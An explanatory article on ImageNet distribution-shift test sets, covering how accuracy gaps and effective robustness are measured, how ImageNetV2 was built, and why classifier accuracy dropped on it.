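# Natural distribution shift test sets for ImageNet classifiers: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch

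## What the test sets are for and how a robustness gap is measured

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. For more than a decade, researchers have ranked classifiers mainly by their accuracy on ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs. Since 2019, several groups have built test sets that keep ImageNet's class names but use different pictures: newly gathered photographs, household objects in odd positions, photographs that one particular model misclassified, sketches, toys and paintings. Researchers test a classifier on these pictures without further training and compare its accuracy on them with its accuracy on ImageNet.

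Two worries motivated these test sets. The first was that researchers had chosen and tuned their models on the same 50,000 ImageNet pictures for years, so the scores might have come to reflect those particular pictures. The second, which would apply even without any tuning, was that people would use classifiers on pictures that hadn't been found by search engines and approved by crowd workers, as ImageNet's were.

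### ImageNet and its labels

The full ImageNet database holds more than 14 million images in almost 22,000 classes, but "ImageNet accuracy" nearly always refers to accuracy on the 2012 version of a smaller subset that the ImageNet team prepared for a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the competition, gives the subset's size as 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, spread over 1,000 classes. The classes come from WordNet, a lexical database that groups English synonyms and arranges the groups from general to specific. None of the 1,000 classes contains another. For example, there are classes for many dog breeds but none for dogs in general.

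To fill a class, the ImageNet team sent its WordNet synonyms to image search engines. Where that returned too few pictures, they added a word from the parent class or translated the query into languages such as Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Many of the results were irrelevant, so workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, sorted them. Each worker saw a grid of candidate pictures with a definition of the class and marked the ones that belonged. The instructions were to accept pictures despite occlusion, clutter, text or other objects in the scene, and to avoid drawings and paintings. Several workers voted on each picture, and the number of votes needed for acceptance varied by class. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) describe these steps in detail in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* because they set out to repeat them. They also recorded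 the share of workers who selected each new picture for its class, which they call the selection frequency.

This history limits what a classifier can learn from ImageNet. The dataset contains pictures that somebody uploaded, a search engine matched to a word, and enough workers recognised. The workers were also told to reject drawings, which are exactly what a test set of sketches contains.

Each picture has only one label, but a photograph of a desk may also show a keyboard, a mouse and a coffee mug, all of them ImageNet classes. The contest therefore used a more lenient measure, top-5 accuracy, alongside top-1 accuracy. Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the model's highest-ranked class is the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the model's five highest-ranked classes. A ten-point drop in top-1 accuracy is not comparable with a ten-point drop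 in top-5 accuracy.

The ImageNet team never published the labels of the 100,000 test images. Contestants could submit a limited number of entries to a server for scoring. The validation labels were public, and most papers report accuracy on the validation set, which in practice serves as the test set. This is the number people mean by "ImageNet accuracy", and researchers spent years tuning their models to improve it.

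The validation set is also not a random sample of the same material as the training set. Recht and colleagues learned from Alex Berg, one of the contest's organisers, that the training images came from several search engines, including Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr, while the validation images came almost entirely from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. The ImageNet team's page for the 2015 contest is less specific and lists "flickr and other search engines" as the source of both the validation and test photographs. If Berg's account is right, even the ordinary ImageNet score involves a small change of source, and the new sets add to it.

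### Natural shifts, synthetic shifts and confounds

A distribution shift occurs when a model's test images come from a different population than its training images. The term comes from statistics, which treats a dataset as a sample from a larger population.

Taori, Dave and colleagues divided shifts into two kinds in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). A shift is natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone altered existing images to test robustness. Their synthetic shifts include added noise, blur, simulated fog and snow, heavy JPEG compression, pictures redone in the style of other pictures, and adversarial examples, which are images with tiny pixel changes computed to mislead a model.

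Here, "natural" describes how an image reached the test set, regardless of what it depicts. A crayon drawing of a goldfish qualifies if someone found it online and did not alter its pixels. Papers use the term differently, however. None of the seven natural shifts that Taori and colleagues tested consisted of drawings. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes two photographic sets (ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A) and two sets of renditions (ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch) as natural shifts and reports one average for the four. *MoETTA* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses "natural, artistic, and adversarial" to describe what ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch add to a benchmark of synthetic corruptions. Averaging the four sets is convenient, but it combines shifts that have little in common, and a method could raise the average by improving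 results on sketches alone.

Synthetic shifts have a large advantage in that the tester compares the same picture before and after the change, so if accuracy falls when fog is added, the fog caused the drop. Two collections of different photographs never match that closely. Recht and colleagues took great care to copy ImageNet's procedure, but they concede that it is hard to show that two collections of images have the same distribution, because neither distribution has a precise definition and building a dataset involves many small choices. The argument for using natural shifts anyway is that a classifier in use faces variation in lighting, scene composition and the objects themselves, and nobody has defined that variation as an operation on pixels.

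Natural shifts bring confounds, which are things that change along with the factor under study and could themselves explain the result. Suppose a test set shows chairs lying on their sides, all photographed in badly lit rooms. If accuracy falls, the cause may be the angle, the light or both, and the overall accuracy is not enough to tell which.

ImageNet itself also contains confounds. Objects in web photographs tend to appear in their usual surroundings and from their usual side, so a classifier can get many pictures right by relying on the surroundings. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) argue in *ObjectNet* that most scientific experiments have controls to stop a subject from succeeding through "trivial correlations in the data", and that large vision datasets historically lacked them. They therefore randomized background, rotation and viewpoint. This deals with correlations between an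 object and its setting, but it does not by itself guarantee that the new photographs match ImageNet's in every other respect.

To interpret accuracy on any of these test sets, a reader needs to know what the makers changed, what they held fixed, what else changed along with it, and whether a model helped to choose the images. ImageNet-A's makers openly used a model. They downloaded a large number of labelled images and kept the ones that ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, got wrong, which guaranteed that model a low score. A model can also influence the selection indirectly. Flickr can sort search results by "relevance" or "interestingness", and Recht and colleagues suspected that classifiers trained on ImageNet might lie behind both orderings. The top results would then be pictures that existing models already handle, so the team sorted by upload date instead.

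### The accuracy gap and effective robustness

The accuracy gap is a model's accuracy on the ImageNet validation set minus its accuracy on the new test set, in percentage points. A model that scores 80% on ImageNet and 70% on the new set has a gap of 10 points. If the new set covers only some of the 1,000 classes, a fair comparison uses ImageNet accuracy on those same classes.

A gap is a failure of the model only if the model could have avoided it. If a tenth of the new labels were wrong, even a perfect classifier would show a gap. Taori and colleagues therefore used only natural shifts whose images people had thoroughly checked for correct labels, though they note that another researcher had questioned some of ObjectNet's labels. Sampling error adds a small uncertainty. Recht and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 test images, a 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage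 point either side of the measured accuracy.

Robustness is measured by the gap between a model's scores on the standard and shifted sets, rather than by its shifted score alone, because accuracy on the standard set is a confound. Better classifiers tend to do better everywhere, so a ranking on the shifted set mostly reflects that. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. One scores 80% on the standard set and 75% on the shifted set, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second scores one point higher on the shifted set, but they would call the first more robust because its accuracy fell by 5 points rather than 14.

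Subtracting one score from the other only partly removes the problem, because the size of the gap may itself depend on how accurate a model is. Effective robustness is Taori and colleagues' correction. They take a pool of standard models, meaning models trained on the ordinary ImageNet training set with no special technique for robustness, and plot each one's accuracy on the shifted set against its accuracy on ImageNet. A curve fitted through the points gives, for any ImageNet accuracy x, the shifted accuracy β(x) that a standard model of that quality would have. For a model f, with accuracy acc₁ on ImageNet and acc₂ on the shifted set, effective robustness is

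ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Effective robustness is zero for a model on the curve and positive for a model above it. In their testbed, the pool contained 78 models.

Taori and colleagues convert each accuracy p to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), and then fit a straight line. The logit spreads out accuracies near 100%, where going from 98% to 99% means removing half the remaining errors, and it keeps the predicted accuracy between 0 and 100%. Recht and colleagues use a similar function, the probit, which is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

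Suppose the fitted line for a shifted set is logit β(x) = logit x − 0.54, and a model scores 80% on ImageNet and 73% on the shifted set. The logit of 0.80 is 1.386. Subtracting 0.54 gives 0.846, which converts back to 70%, the score the line predicts for a standard model with the same ImageNet accuracy. The model's effective robustness is therefore 73 − 70 = 3 points, and its accuracy gap is 80 − 73 = 7 points.

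An ordinary model that scores 90% on ImageNet and lies exactly on the line has a predicted and actual accuracy of 84% on the shifted set, so its gap is 6 points and its effective robustness is zero. A ranking by gap would put this model ahead of the first model. It is more accurate on both sets, but it handles the shift no better than its ImageNet accuracy predicts. This distinction matters most when someone proposes a new training method and reports a higher score on a shifted set, since any method that raises accuracy in general would also raise that score.

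Effective robustness can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose a training technique lowers a standard model's accuracy from 80% to 70% on ImageNet and from 70% to 62% on the shifted set. The line predicts 57.6% on the shifted set for a model with 70% ImageNet accuracy, so effective robustness is 4.4 points even though the model got worse on both sets. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is accuracy on the shifted set with the technique minus accuracy without it. Here it is −8 points. They say a useful technique should have both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness.

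The correction depends on which models are used to fit the curve. Taori and colleagues caution that on other shifts the baseline may follow a different trend, and may depend on things besides ImageNet accuracy, such as a model's architecture. An effective robustness of zero also doesn't mean that a model keeps its accuracy under the shift. Every standard model could lose 30 points on a test set and still have an effective robustness near zero, because the curve would include that loss. The gap is the accuracy a model loses, while effective robustness shows whether that loss is smaller than the curve predicts. Neither measure shows which property of the images caused the loss.

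### The five main sets

ObjectNet has 313 classes, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet's. Only pictures in the shared classes can test an ImageNet classifier directly, and there are 18,574 of these, according to *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021). ImageNetV2 has three versions of equal size, which differ in how readily crowd workers accepted the pictures.

| Test set | Year | Source of images | Images | Classes | Intended change |
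|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 2019 | Flickr | 10,000 per version | 1,000 | None beyond new pictures: a repeat of the validation set's collection |
| ObjectNet | 2019 | Photographs that crowd workers took in their own homes | 50,000 (18,574 in shared classes) | 313 (113 shared with ImageNet) | Random background, rotation and viewpoint |
| ImageNet-A | 2019 | Flickr, DuckDuckGo, iNaturalist and other sites | 7,500 | 200 | Only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified |
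| ImageNet-Sketch | 2019 | Google image search | About 50,000 | 1,000 | Black-and-white sketches in place of photographs |
| ImageNet-R | 2020 | Mostly Flickr | 30,000 | 200 | Renditions such as paintings, cartoons, toys and sculptures |

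## ImageNetV2: repeating the collection of the validation set

Recht and three colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, collected new images for ImageNetV2, following the ImageNet team's procedure for the validation set as closely as they could, and tested 67 existing classifiers on them. Accuracy was roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original validation set. If an ImageNet score measures how well a classifier recognises objects in photographs of this kind, the two scores should have matched to within about one point.

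### Gathering the candidates

The group repeated the collection of the validation set rather than the training set partly for convenience, since they only had to search Flickr and could inspect what each class looked like. Any overfitting from years of tuning should also show up in results on the validation set.

Recht and colleagues searched for photographs taken and uploaded between 11 July 2012 and 11 July 2013, starting the day after the final public release of the 2012 data. Using ImageNet's own period would have avoided any change in what people photograph and upload, but the ImageNet team might already have taken most of the good pictures from those years, and the remaining ones might include near-copies of training images. They stopped at 10,000 images because a larger set would have needed a longer period, and so would have drifted further from the original.

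For each class, the ImageNetV2 team searched Flickr for every WordNet synonym and downloaded up to 100 pictures, expecting about one in ten to be usable. If a class had too few pictures, they broadened the search terms much as the ImageNet team had done, raised the limit to 200 and extended the date range by a year. This produced 208,145 candidate pictures.

A near-copy of a training picture tests memory more than recognition, so the group handled near-copies separately. For each candidate, they computed the 30 most similar images under each of three similarity measures and checked the closest pairs by eye. They also removed repeated shots of a single event, such as the many pictures of the same scene at the 2012 Olympics for the class "horizontal bar".

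### Selection frequency and the matched sample

Mechanical Turk workers saw the pictures in grids of 48, and at least ten workers judged each picture. A picture's selection frequency is the fraction of these workers who ticked it, or 0.8 if eight of ten did.

The ImageNet team had not published how many votes each class required, and nobody could reassemble its workers from 2010 to 2012. Recht and colleagues therefore hid at least six original validation pictures in every grid, three from the class in question and three from a similar class, so that the same workers judged old and new pictures under the same conditions. This gave them at least 20 judged validation pictures per class.

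The original validation images had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so workers quite often did not select an image for its official label. The frequency varied a lot between classes. Validation images of African elephants mostly scored between 0.8 and 1.0. Workers often confused "nail", the fastener, with fingernails, and the images in that class scored much lower.

To reproduce this mixture, the group sorted the judged validation images of each class into five bins by selection frequency, from 0–0.2 up to 0.8–1.0, and drew ten new images per class in the same proportions. If 40% of a class's validation images fell between 0.6 and 0.8, about four of its ten new images came from that bin. When a bin ran out, they took an image from the next higher bin, which made the set slightly easier but affected only 0.8% of the images. The new set had an average selection frequency of 0.73.

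Finally, the researchers looked at every picture themselves, next to a sample of validation pictures from the same class. They removed wrong labels, drawings, blurred shots and pictures that looked clearly unlike the validation set. In one version, about half the "great white shark" pictures showed museum models or statues, which were rarer in the validation set, so the researchers replaced some of them with pictures of live sharks. They went through 33 rounds before they stopped finding things to fix.

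Recht and colleagues admit that some of these decisions were subjective, so their hand-picking could have caused the drop in accuracy. However, they saved every intermediate version of the set and ran no classifier on any of them until the set was final. When they then tested the earlier versions, they found that the review had raised a ResNet's accuracy by about 4 points, so the drop would have been larger without it.

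### What the classifiers scored

The 67 models included Fisher vectors, a technique from before deep networks became standard, and AlexNet, which won the 2012 contest. PNASNet, a 2018 network designed by an automated search, had the highest ImageNet accuracy of the 67.

| Model | ImageNet validation (top-1, %) | ImageNetV2 (top-1, %) | Gap (points) | Rank, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
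| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 63.3 | 12.8 | 37 → 39 |
| VGG-19 (batch normalization) | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 → 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |
| Fisher vectors (largest version) | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 65 → 65 |

Every convolutional network lost between 10.3 and 13.6 points. All the models in the table except Fisher vectors are convolutional networks. PNASNet's top-5 accuracy fell from 96.2% to 90.1%. The best contest entries had reached 89% on the original pictures in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so Recht and colleagues estimated that the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress.

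The ranking of the 67 models hardly changed. None moved more than five places, and most of the swaps involved models whose scores were within a point of each other. This is reassuring for anyone using ImageNet to choose between two architectures, but the drop of 11 to 14 points means that ImageNet accuracy seriously overstates how often a classifier will be right on new photographs.

A straight line describes the convolutional networks well:

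new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

with both accuracies in percent. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.07 to 1.19. A model at 60% on the old set should score about 46% on the new one, and a model at 80% about 69%. The better model loses fewer points.

### Three possible sources of the drop

Recht and colleagues split the difference between the two scores into three parts. Call the original test set S and the new one S′, and call the populations from which they come D and D′. Write L for a model's error rate, so that L_S is its error on the original pictures and L_D is the error it would show on an unlimited supply of pictures from the same population. Then

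L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′).

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap. It measures how much the score on the original images overstates the model's accuracy because researchers tuned the model on those images. The second is the distribution gap, the effect of any systematic difference between the two populations. The third is the generalization gap, which here means chance variation from drawing the 10,000 new images.

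Chance is too small a factor to explain the drop. Nobody had tuned a model on the new images, so standard confidence intervals apply, and even a 99.99% interval extends only about two points either side of the measured accuracy. The other two terms are harder to separate because both contain L_D, which nobody can measure. For a single model, an 11-point drop could come entirely from adaptivity, entirely from the change in distribution, or from any mixture of the two.

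### Why a slope above 1 speaks against overfitting

Tuning can inflate a score even when researchers are honest. Suppose a researcher tries twenty settings and publishes the one with the best validation accuracy. Only part of that setting's advantage is real, and the rest is a chance fit to the 50,000 validation images. The next researcher starts from that setting and repeats the process. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) explains that overfitting is of little concern if researchers design all the models before seeing any score, since test sets usually hold at least ten thousand examples, but that it becomes a danger when earlier scores guide the design of later models. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that an analyst who uses earlier scores this way can, in principle, overfit substantially after relatively few evaluations on the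 test set.

If this had happened on ImageNet, it should have affected later models most, because they came out of more rounds of selection. Their apparent gains would have been partly luck, which would not carry over to new pictures. A plot of accuracy on new pictures against accuracy on the original validation set would then have a slope below 1. In the worst case, validation accuracy would have risen for years while accuracy on new pictures did not improve.

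Recht and colleagues found that six years of gains on the old pictures carried over in full to the new ones. PNASNet beats AlexNet by 26.4 points on the old pictures and by 28.2 on the new. They ran the same experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Experiments on CIFAR-10 take far less compute, and researchers have probably tuned their models on it much more. The slope of new accuracy against old accuracy was 1.69, and the best model lost only 3 points while the worst lost 15. They also re-tuned a VGG network on the new CIFAR-10 pictures to check whether its settings suited only the old ones. The best setting they found raised accuracy on the new pictures from 85.3% to 85.8%, which recovered little of the roughly 8-point drop.

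This argument cannot rule out a form of overfitting in which any tuning on the validation set, however brief, inflates every model's score by the same amount, say five points. Every model would then lose those five points on new pictures, which would lower the whole line without changing its slope or the ranking. Recht and colleagues concede this. To rule it out, they would have needed pictures from the original collection that had been withheld from the start, and they knew of no such set for ImageNet.

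The indirect evidence is against a large constant penalty. In one experiment, the group removed five sets of 50,000 pictures from the training data. For each set, they trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on the remaining training pictures plus the validation pictures, then tested it on the removed set. If the network's design had suited the validation pictures in particular, it should have done worse on the removed sets. Its top-5 accuracy was 92.5% on the original validation set, between 92.5% and 92.7% on the five removed sets, and 84.7% on ImageNetV2. This isn't conclusive, since researchers also choose settings that fit the training pictures well, but a penalty large enough to explain the drop on ImageNetV2 should have been visible in these results.

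In *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019) tested for overfitting without collecting new photographs. They altered the original test pictures to mislead the model, then reweighted the results to get a second estimate of its error. If the model is independent of the test set, this estimate should agree with the ordinary one. Their method correctly detected overfitting to the training set and found none to the ImageNet test set. The method may be too weak to detect it, however, so this is weaker evidence than a test set kept unused would provide.

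On Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, organisers hold back part of their data for the final ranking. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, a study of a hundred Kaggle competitions found little evidence of substantial overfitting on such data. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says that this study and the stable ranking on ImageNetV2 deeply surprised people who had expected the reuse of test sets to do harm. None of these contests used ImageNet, but their results make it less plausible that a few rounds of tuning usually cause a drop of five or ten points.

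It is less clear why reuse did so little damage. Recht and colleagues offer two explanations and say their data barely favour either. One is that the field behaves somewhat like the Ladder, an algorithm that protects contest leaderboards by restricting how competitors interact with the test set. The other is that researchers explore only some of the possible classifiers. They train similar networks in similar ways on the same pictures, which leaves few candidates that could do well on the validation set by luck alone. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) develops the second idea. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) still attributes the ImageNetV2 drop largely to distribution shift.

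### Three versions of the set

That leaves the distribution gap, and the group had direct evidence that a small change in how images are selected can produce a large gap. They built three test sets from the same pool of Flickr candidates, each with ten images per class and labels they had checked by hand. The figures above all come from MatchedFrequency, which copies the validation set's mixture of selection frequencies. Threshold0.7 draws its images from those with a selection frequency of at least 0.7, and TopImages takes the ten images in each class with the highest selection frequency.

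| Version | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 (points) | Average change in top-5 (points) | PNASNet top-1 (%) | AlexNet top-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 | −8.2 | 72.2 | 44.0 |
| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 | −1.2 | 80.2 | 51.3 |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 | +1.8 | 83.9 | 58.2 |

The models score higher on TopImages than on the original validation set, even though its pictures are new. Average top-1 accuracy differs by about 14 points between the hardest and easiest versions of ImageNetV2. This is roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks in the experiment, excluding AlexNet and two small networks of similar accuracy. The choice of which correctly labelled pictures to keep therefore changes accuracy about as much as several years of work on architectures.

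Accuracy on ImageNetV2 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version was used. TensorFlow's catalogue page for the dataset, *imagenet v2*, offers all three versions, with MatchedFrequency as the default. A later section discusses which version to use when reporting results.

Selection frequency also affects accuracy within a single set. Models average about 20 percentage points lower on MatchedFrequency pictures with a selection frequency between 0.4 and 0.6 than on the whole set. Accuracy also drops on such pictures in the original validation set, but by less. Recht and colleagues note that one could use this effect to build an even harder set in which every label is correct and the average selection frequency is still above 0.5.

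Selection frequency does not explain the whole drop, though. When the group compared old and new pictures from the same frequency bin, the models still did worse on the new ones, by about 20 points in the middle bins and 5 to 10 in the lowest and highest. If frequency captured difficulty, two pictures with the same measured frequency should be about equally hard. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) traces a bias to the matching step, because about ten votes give only a rough estimate of a picture's frequency. The next section examines how much of the drop this bias explains.

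The slope for top-5 accuracy on TopImages is 0.88, clearly below 1, which also fits less well with the case against overfitting. Recht and colleagues leave open whether this reflects slight overfitting or just scores approaching 100%. The second explanation seems more likely, because PNASNet already scores 97.2% on TopImages and has almost no room to score higher.

### A model in which harder pictures produce a straight line

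Surprisingly, 67 models with very different designs fall on one line. Recht and colleagues show how this could happen if the new images are harder in the same way for every model.

Suppose every picture has a difficulty τ and every model has a skill s, both numbers on a common scale. Suppose also that the model classifies the picture correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is at most x. A model is then right half the time when its skill equals the picture's difficulty, and 84% of the time when its skill is one unit higher.

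Now suppose the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model's accuracy on the set is the average of Φ(s − τ) over all pictures. To work it out, let Z be a standard normal draw that is independent of τ. Then Φ(s − τ) is the probability that Z ≤ s − τ, which is the same as Z + τ ≤ s. The sum Z + τ is itself normal, with mean μ and variance σ² + 1, so

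accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

Applying the inverse of Φ to both sides gives the probit of the accuracy, written a here:

a = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1).

For two test sets with parameters μ₁, σ₁ and μ₂, σ₂, solve the first equation for the skill, s = μ₁ + a₁√(σ₁² + 1), and put the result into the second:

a₂ = u·a₁ + v, with u = √(σ₁² + 1) / √(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₂² + 1).

Since u and v depend only on the test sets and not on the skill s, every model lies on the same straight line. Because u is positive, the models rank in the same order on both test sets.

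If both spreads are 1 and the new pictures are harder by 0.5 on average, then u = 1 and v = −0.5/√2 = −0.354. A model with 80% accuracy has a probit of 0.842. Subtracting 0.354 leaves 0.488, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 69%. For a model with 60% accuracy, the probit falls from 0.253 to −0.100, which corresponds to about 46%. The fitted line for ImageNetV2 gives almost exactly the same values for these two models.

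The example also shows that the slope can exceed 1 without the better models being especially robust. Both models lose 0.354 on the probit scale, but the gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to nearly 23, because a fixed drop on that scale corresponds to more percentage points near 50% than near 100%. Recht and colleagues describe robustness as improving with accuracy, which is true in percentage points. On the probit scale, the trend slightly reverses. PNASNet falls by 0.36 and AlexNet by 0.31, so the slope is a little below 1.

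The slope below 1 is only weak evidence of overfitting. PNASNet's accuracy dropped by 10.7 points, and the drop would have been about 1.5 points smaller if PNASNet had fallen only as much as AlexNet on this scale. A slightly wider spread of difficulty in the new set would also produce a slope below 1, even without overfitting.

The probit scale fits the data better overall. The straight line in percentages leaves out the Fisher vector models. For the weakest of them, which scored 21.2% on the original images, that line would predict about 3% on the new ones, but the model scored 15.0%. On the probit scale, one line fits all 67 models, whose accuracies on the original images range from 21% to 83%.

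Recht and colleagues stress that their model is an illustration and that other S-shaped curves would work as well as Φ. The model also treats difficulty as a single number and doesn't explain what makes a picture difficult. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) derives a similar line from assumptions about the data, with two classes whose examples form Gaussian clouds and a shift that changes the clouds' centres and spread. If a linear classifier has learned nothing about the random direction of the shift, its accuracies before and after the shift give a point close to a straight line on the probit scale. In simulations, some nonlinear classifiers follow the same trend.

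Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, assume that two models agree more often than their accuracies alone would imply, and show that a linear trend must follow unless the shift is large. The difficulty model also has this property, since all its classifiers tend to fail on the same hard images. If this assumption holds, the linear trend depends as much on the similarity of the classifiers as on the images, and a classifier that tended to fail on different images could be far from the line.

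## Why accuracy fell on ImageNetV2

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Logan Engstrom, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argue that ImageNetV2 came out harder than intended because its makers matched its pictures to the original ImageNet's using about ten votes per picture. They estimate that this accounts for about 8 of the roughly 12 points that classifiers lost. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues found that five people did equally well on both test sets. This group, which included all four makers of ImageNetV2, took the result as evidence of a real weakness in the classifiers.

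### Matching on a noisy measurement

Researchers in medicine often match groups before comparing them. For example, a repeat of a drug trial for a disease of old age needs patients of similar ages to those in the original. Age is easy to record exactly, but a study has to estimate a picture's true selection frequency (the share of all possible workers who would tick it) from the few workers it hires.

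Engstrom and colleagues explain the consequence with two piles of coins. Pile A holds rigged coins that always land heads, and pile B holds fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and, to match pile A, keeps only the coins from pile B that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. The two groups now have identical records, but if the person flips them again, the coins from pile B will land heads only about half the time. The first ten flips can't reveal this difference because the person used them to choose the coins.

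Many of the Flickr candidates for ImageNetV2 were poor examples of their class, so if eight of ten workers ticked one, that count was more likely to overstate than understate the share of people who would accept it. A count of eight was less likely to be an overstatement for the original validation pictures, because they had already passed a vote when the ImageNet team built the set. Matching old and new pictures by count therefore tends to pair an old picture with a new one that fewer people would accept. Recht and colleagues checked that the two sets had similar average selection frequencies, but they used the same votes that had selected the pictures, so the check had the same bias.

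A simple model gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose the true selection frequencies in the Flickr pool follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. Suppose ImageNet's follow the same curve with α + 1 in place of α, which shifts it towards higher frequencies. If n workers judge each picture and the team matches on their votes, the true frequencies in the new set follow the mixture

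n/(n + α + β) · Beta(α + 1, β) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · Beta(α, β).

The first part is the intended distribution and the second is the raw Flickr pool. With ten workers and both parameters at 2, the weights are 10/14 and 4/14, so the replica is 71% intended distribution and 29% raw pool. With forty workers, the intended distribution's share would be 91%, and it would stay below 100% with any finite number.

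The reason for the mixture is easy to see in this example. Matching keeps a candidate with a probability proportional to how much more common its vote count is in ImageNet than on Flickr. For a candidate with k votes out of ten, that ratio is (k + 2)/7. A picture with true frequency s gets 10s votes on average, so its average weight is (10s + 2)/7. If the team knew s exactly, the correct weight would be 2s. The weight it actually gets equals

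(5/7) · 2s + (2/7) · 1,

which is five parts correct matching and two parts keeping every picture regardless of quality. A picture that nobody would ever knowingly tick should have weight zero, but it gets 2/7.

Engstrom and colleagues use this model only as an illustration. The real pool may not follow such a curve, so the 29% is not an estimate for ImageNetV2.

### New votes from forty workers per picture

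To find out whether this had happened, Engstrom and colleagues collected new votes on all of ImageNetV2 and on part of the validation set. Each grid of 48 pictures contained 10 from the validation set, 10 from ImageNetV2, 22 other Flickr pictures and 6 controls that mostly belonged to other classes. Forty workers judged each picture.

| Average selection frequency | ImageNet validation | ImageNetV2 |
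|---|---|---|
| First study, about 10 workers per picture | 71% | 73% |
| Remeasurement, 40 workers per picture | 85.2% | 80.7% |

ImageNetV2 went from two points ahead to 4.5 points behind. Both averages also rose, which doesn't follow from the coin argument. Engstrom and colleagues attribute the rise to changes in the task. They paid workers more, accepted only those with a good record, shuffled the pictures, and put more good examples in each grid. The workers couldn't tell which set a picture came from, so these changes should have affected both sets about equally.

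The original votes support the same conclusion, and the new procedure could not have affected them. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five votes per picture instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise in the votes causes part of it. They also matched on five votes and set the rest aside. The resulting pictures averaged 0.71 on the votes used to select them, the same as the validation set, but 0.69 on the votes set aside.

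In a third check, they first removed weak candidates by keeping only those that at least two of four other workers had ticked, then matched as before. The new sample had almost the same measured selection frequency as one drawn from the full pool, but classifiers scored about 3 points higher on it. If the matching had been exact, the quality of the starting pool should not have affected accuracy.

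### From 11.7 points to 3.6

A lower selection frequency matters here only if it lowers accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues measure this effect by estimating the accuracy a classifier would have on ImageNetV2 if the pictures there had the same distribution of true selection frequencies as ImageNet's. Suppose, for example, that 80% of ImageNet's pictures are easy and 20% are hard, while ImageNetV2 has 70% and 30%. A classifier that gets 80% of easy pictures and 40% of hard ones right scores 68% on ImageNetV2. It would score 72% with ImageNet's proportions, so the different mixture lowers its score by 4 percentage points.

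With a continuous range of frequencies, the reweighted accuracy is

A* = ∫ g(s) p₁(s) ds,

where g(s) is the classifier's accuracy on ImageNetV2 pictures with true selection frequency s, and p₁(s) describes how common that frequency is in ImageNet. The accuracy gap then splits into ImageNet accuracy minus A*, which selection frequency can't explain, and A* minus ImageNetV2 accuracy, which it can. Averaged over the classifiers in their experiment, the uncorrected gap was 11.7 points, plus or minus 1.0.

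Nobody observes s, so it has to be estimated. The simplest estimate treats the share of the forty workers who ticked a picture as its true frequency, which cuts the gap to 5.7 points. This is still a form of matching on noisy votes, so it should correct too little. Consistent with that, the corrected accuracy kept rising as the group used more votes per picture.

The second estimate uses the jackknife, a standard method for reducing this kind of bias. It recomputes the result with each vote left out in turn, measures how much the result changes between 39 votes and 40, and extrapolates to an unlimited number of votes. This assumes that the bias is roughly proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of votes. The estimated gap falls to 4.6 points. A plot of the estimates against 1/n was nearly straight, but the direction of its slight curve suggests that the jackknife also corrects too little.

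For the third estimate, Engstrom and colleagues model the noise directly. They assume that the true frequencies in each set follow a mixture of three beta distributions, that each worker independently ticks a picture with a probability equal to its true frequency, and that a classifier's accuracy varies smoothly with that frequency. They fit this model to the votes and the classifiers' results, then use it to calculate A*. The remaining gap is 3.6 ± 1.5 points. Selection frequency would then account for 8.1 of the 11.7 points, or about 70%.

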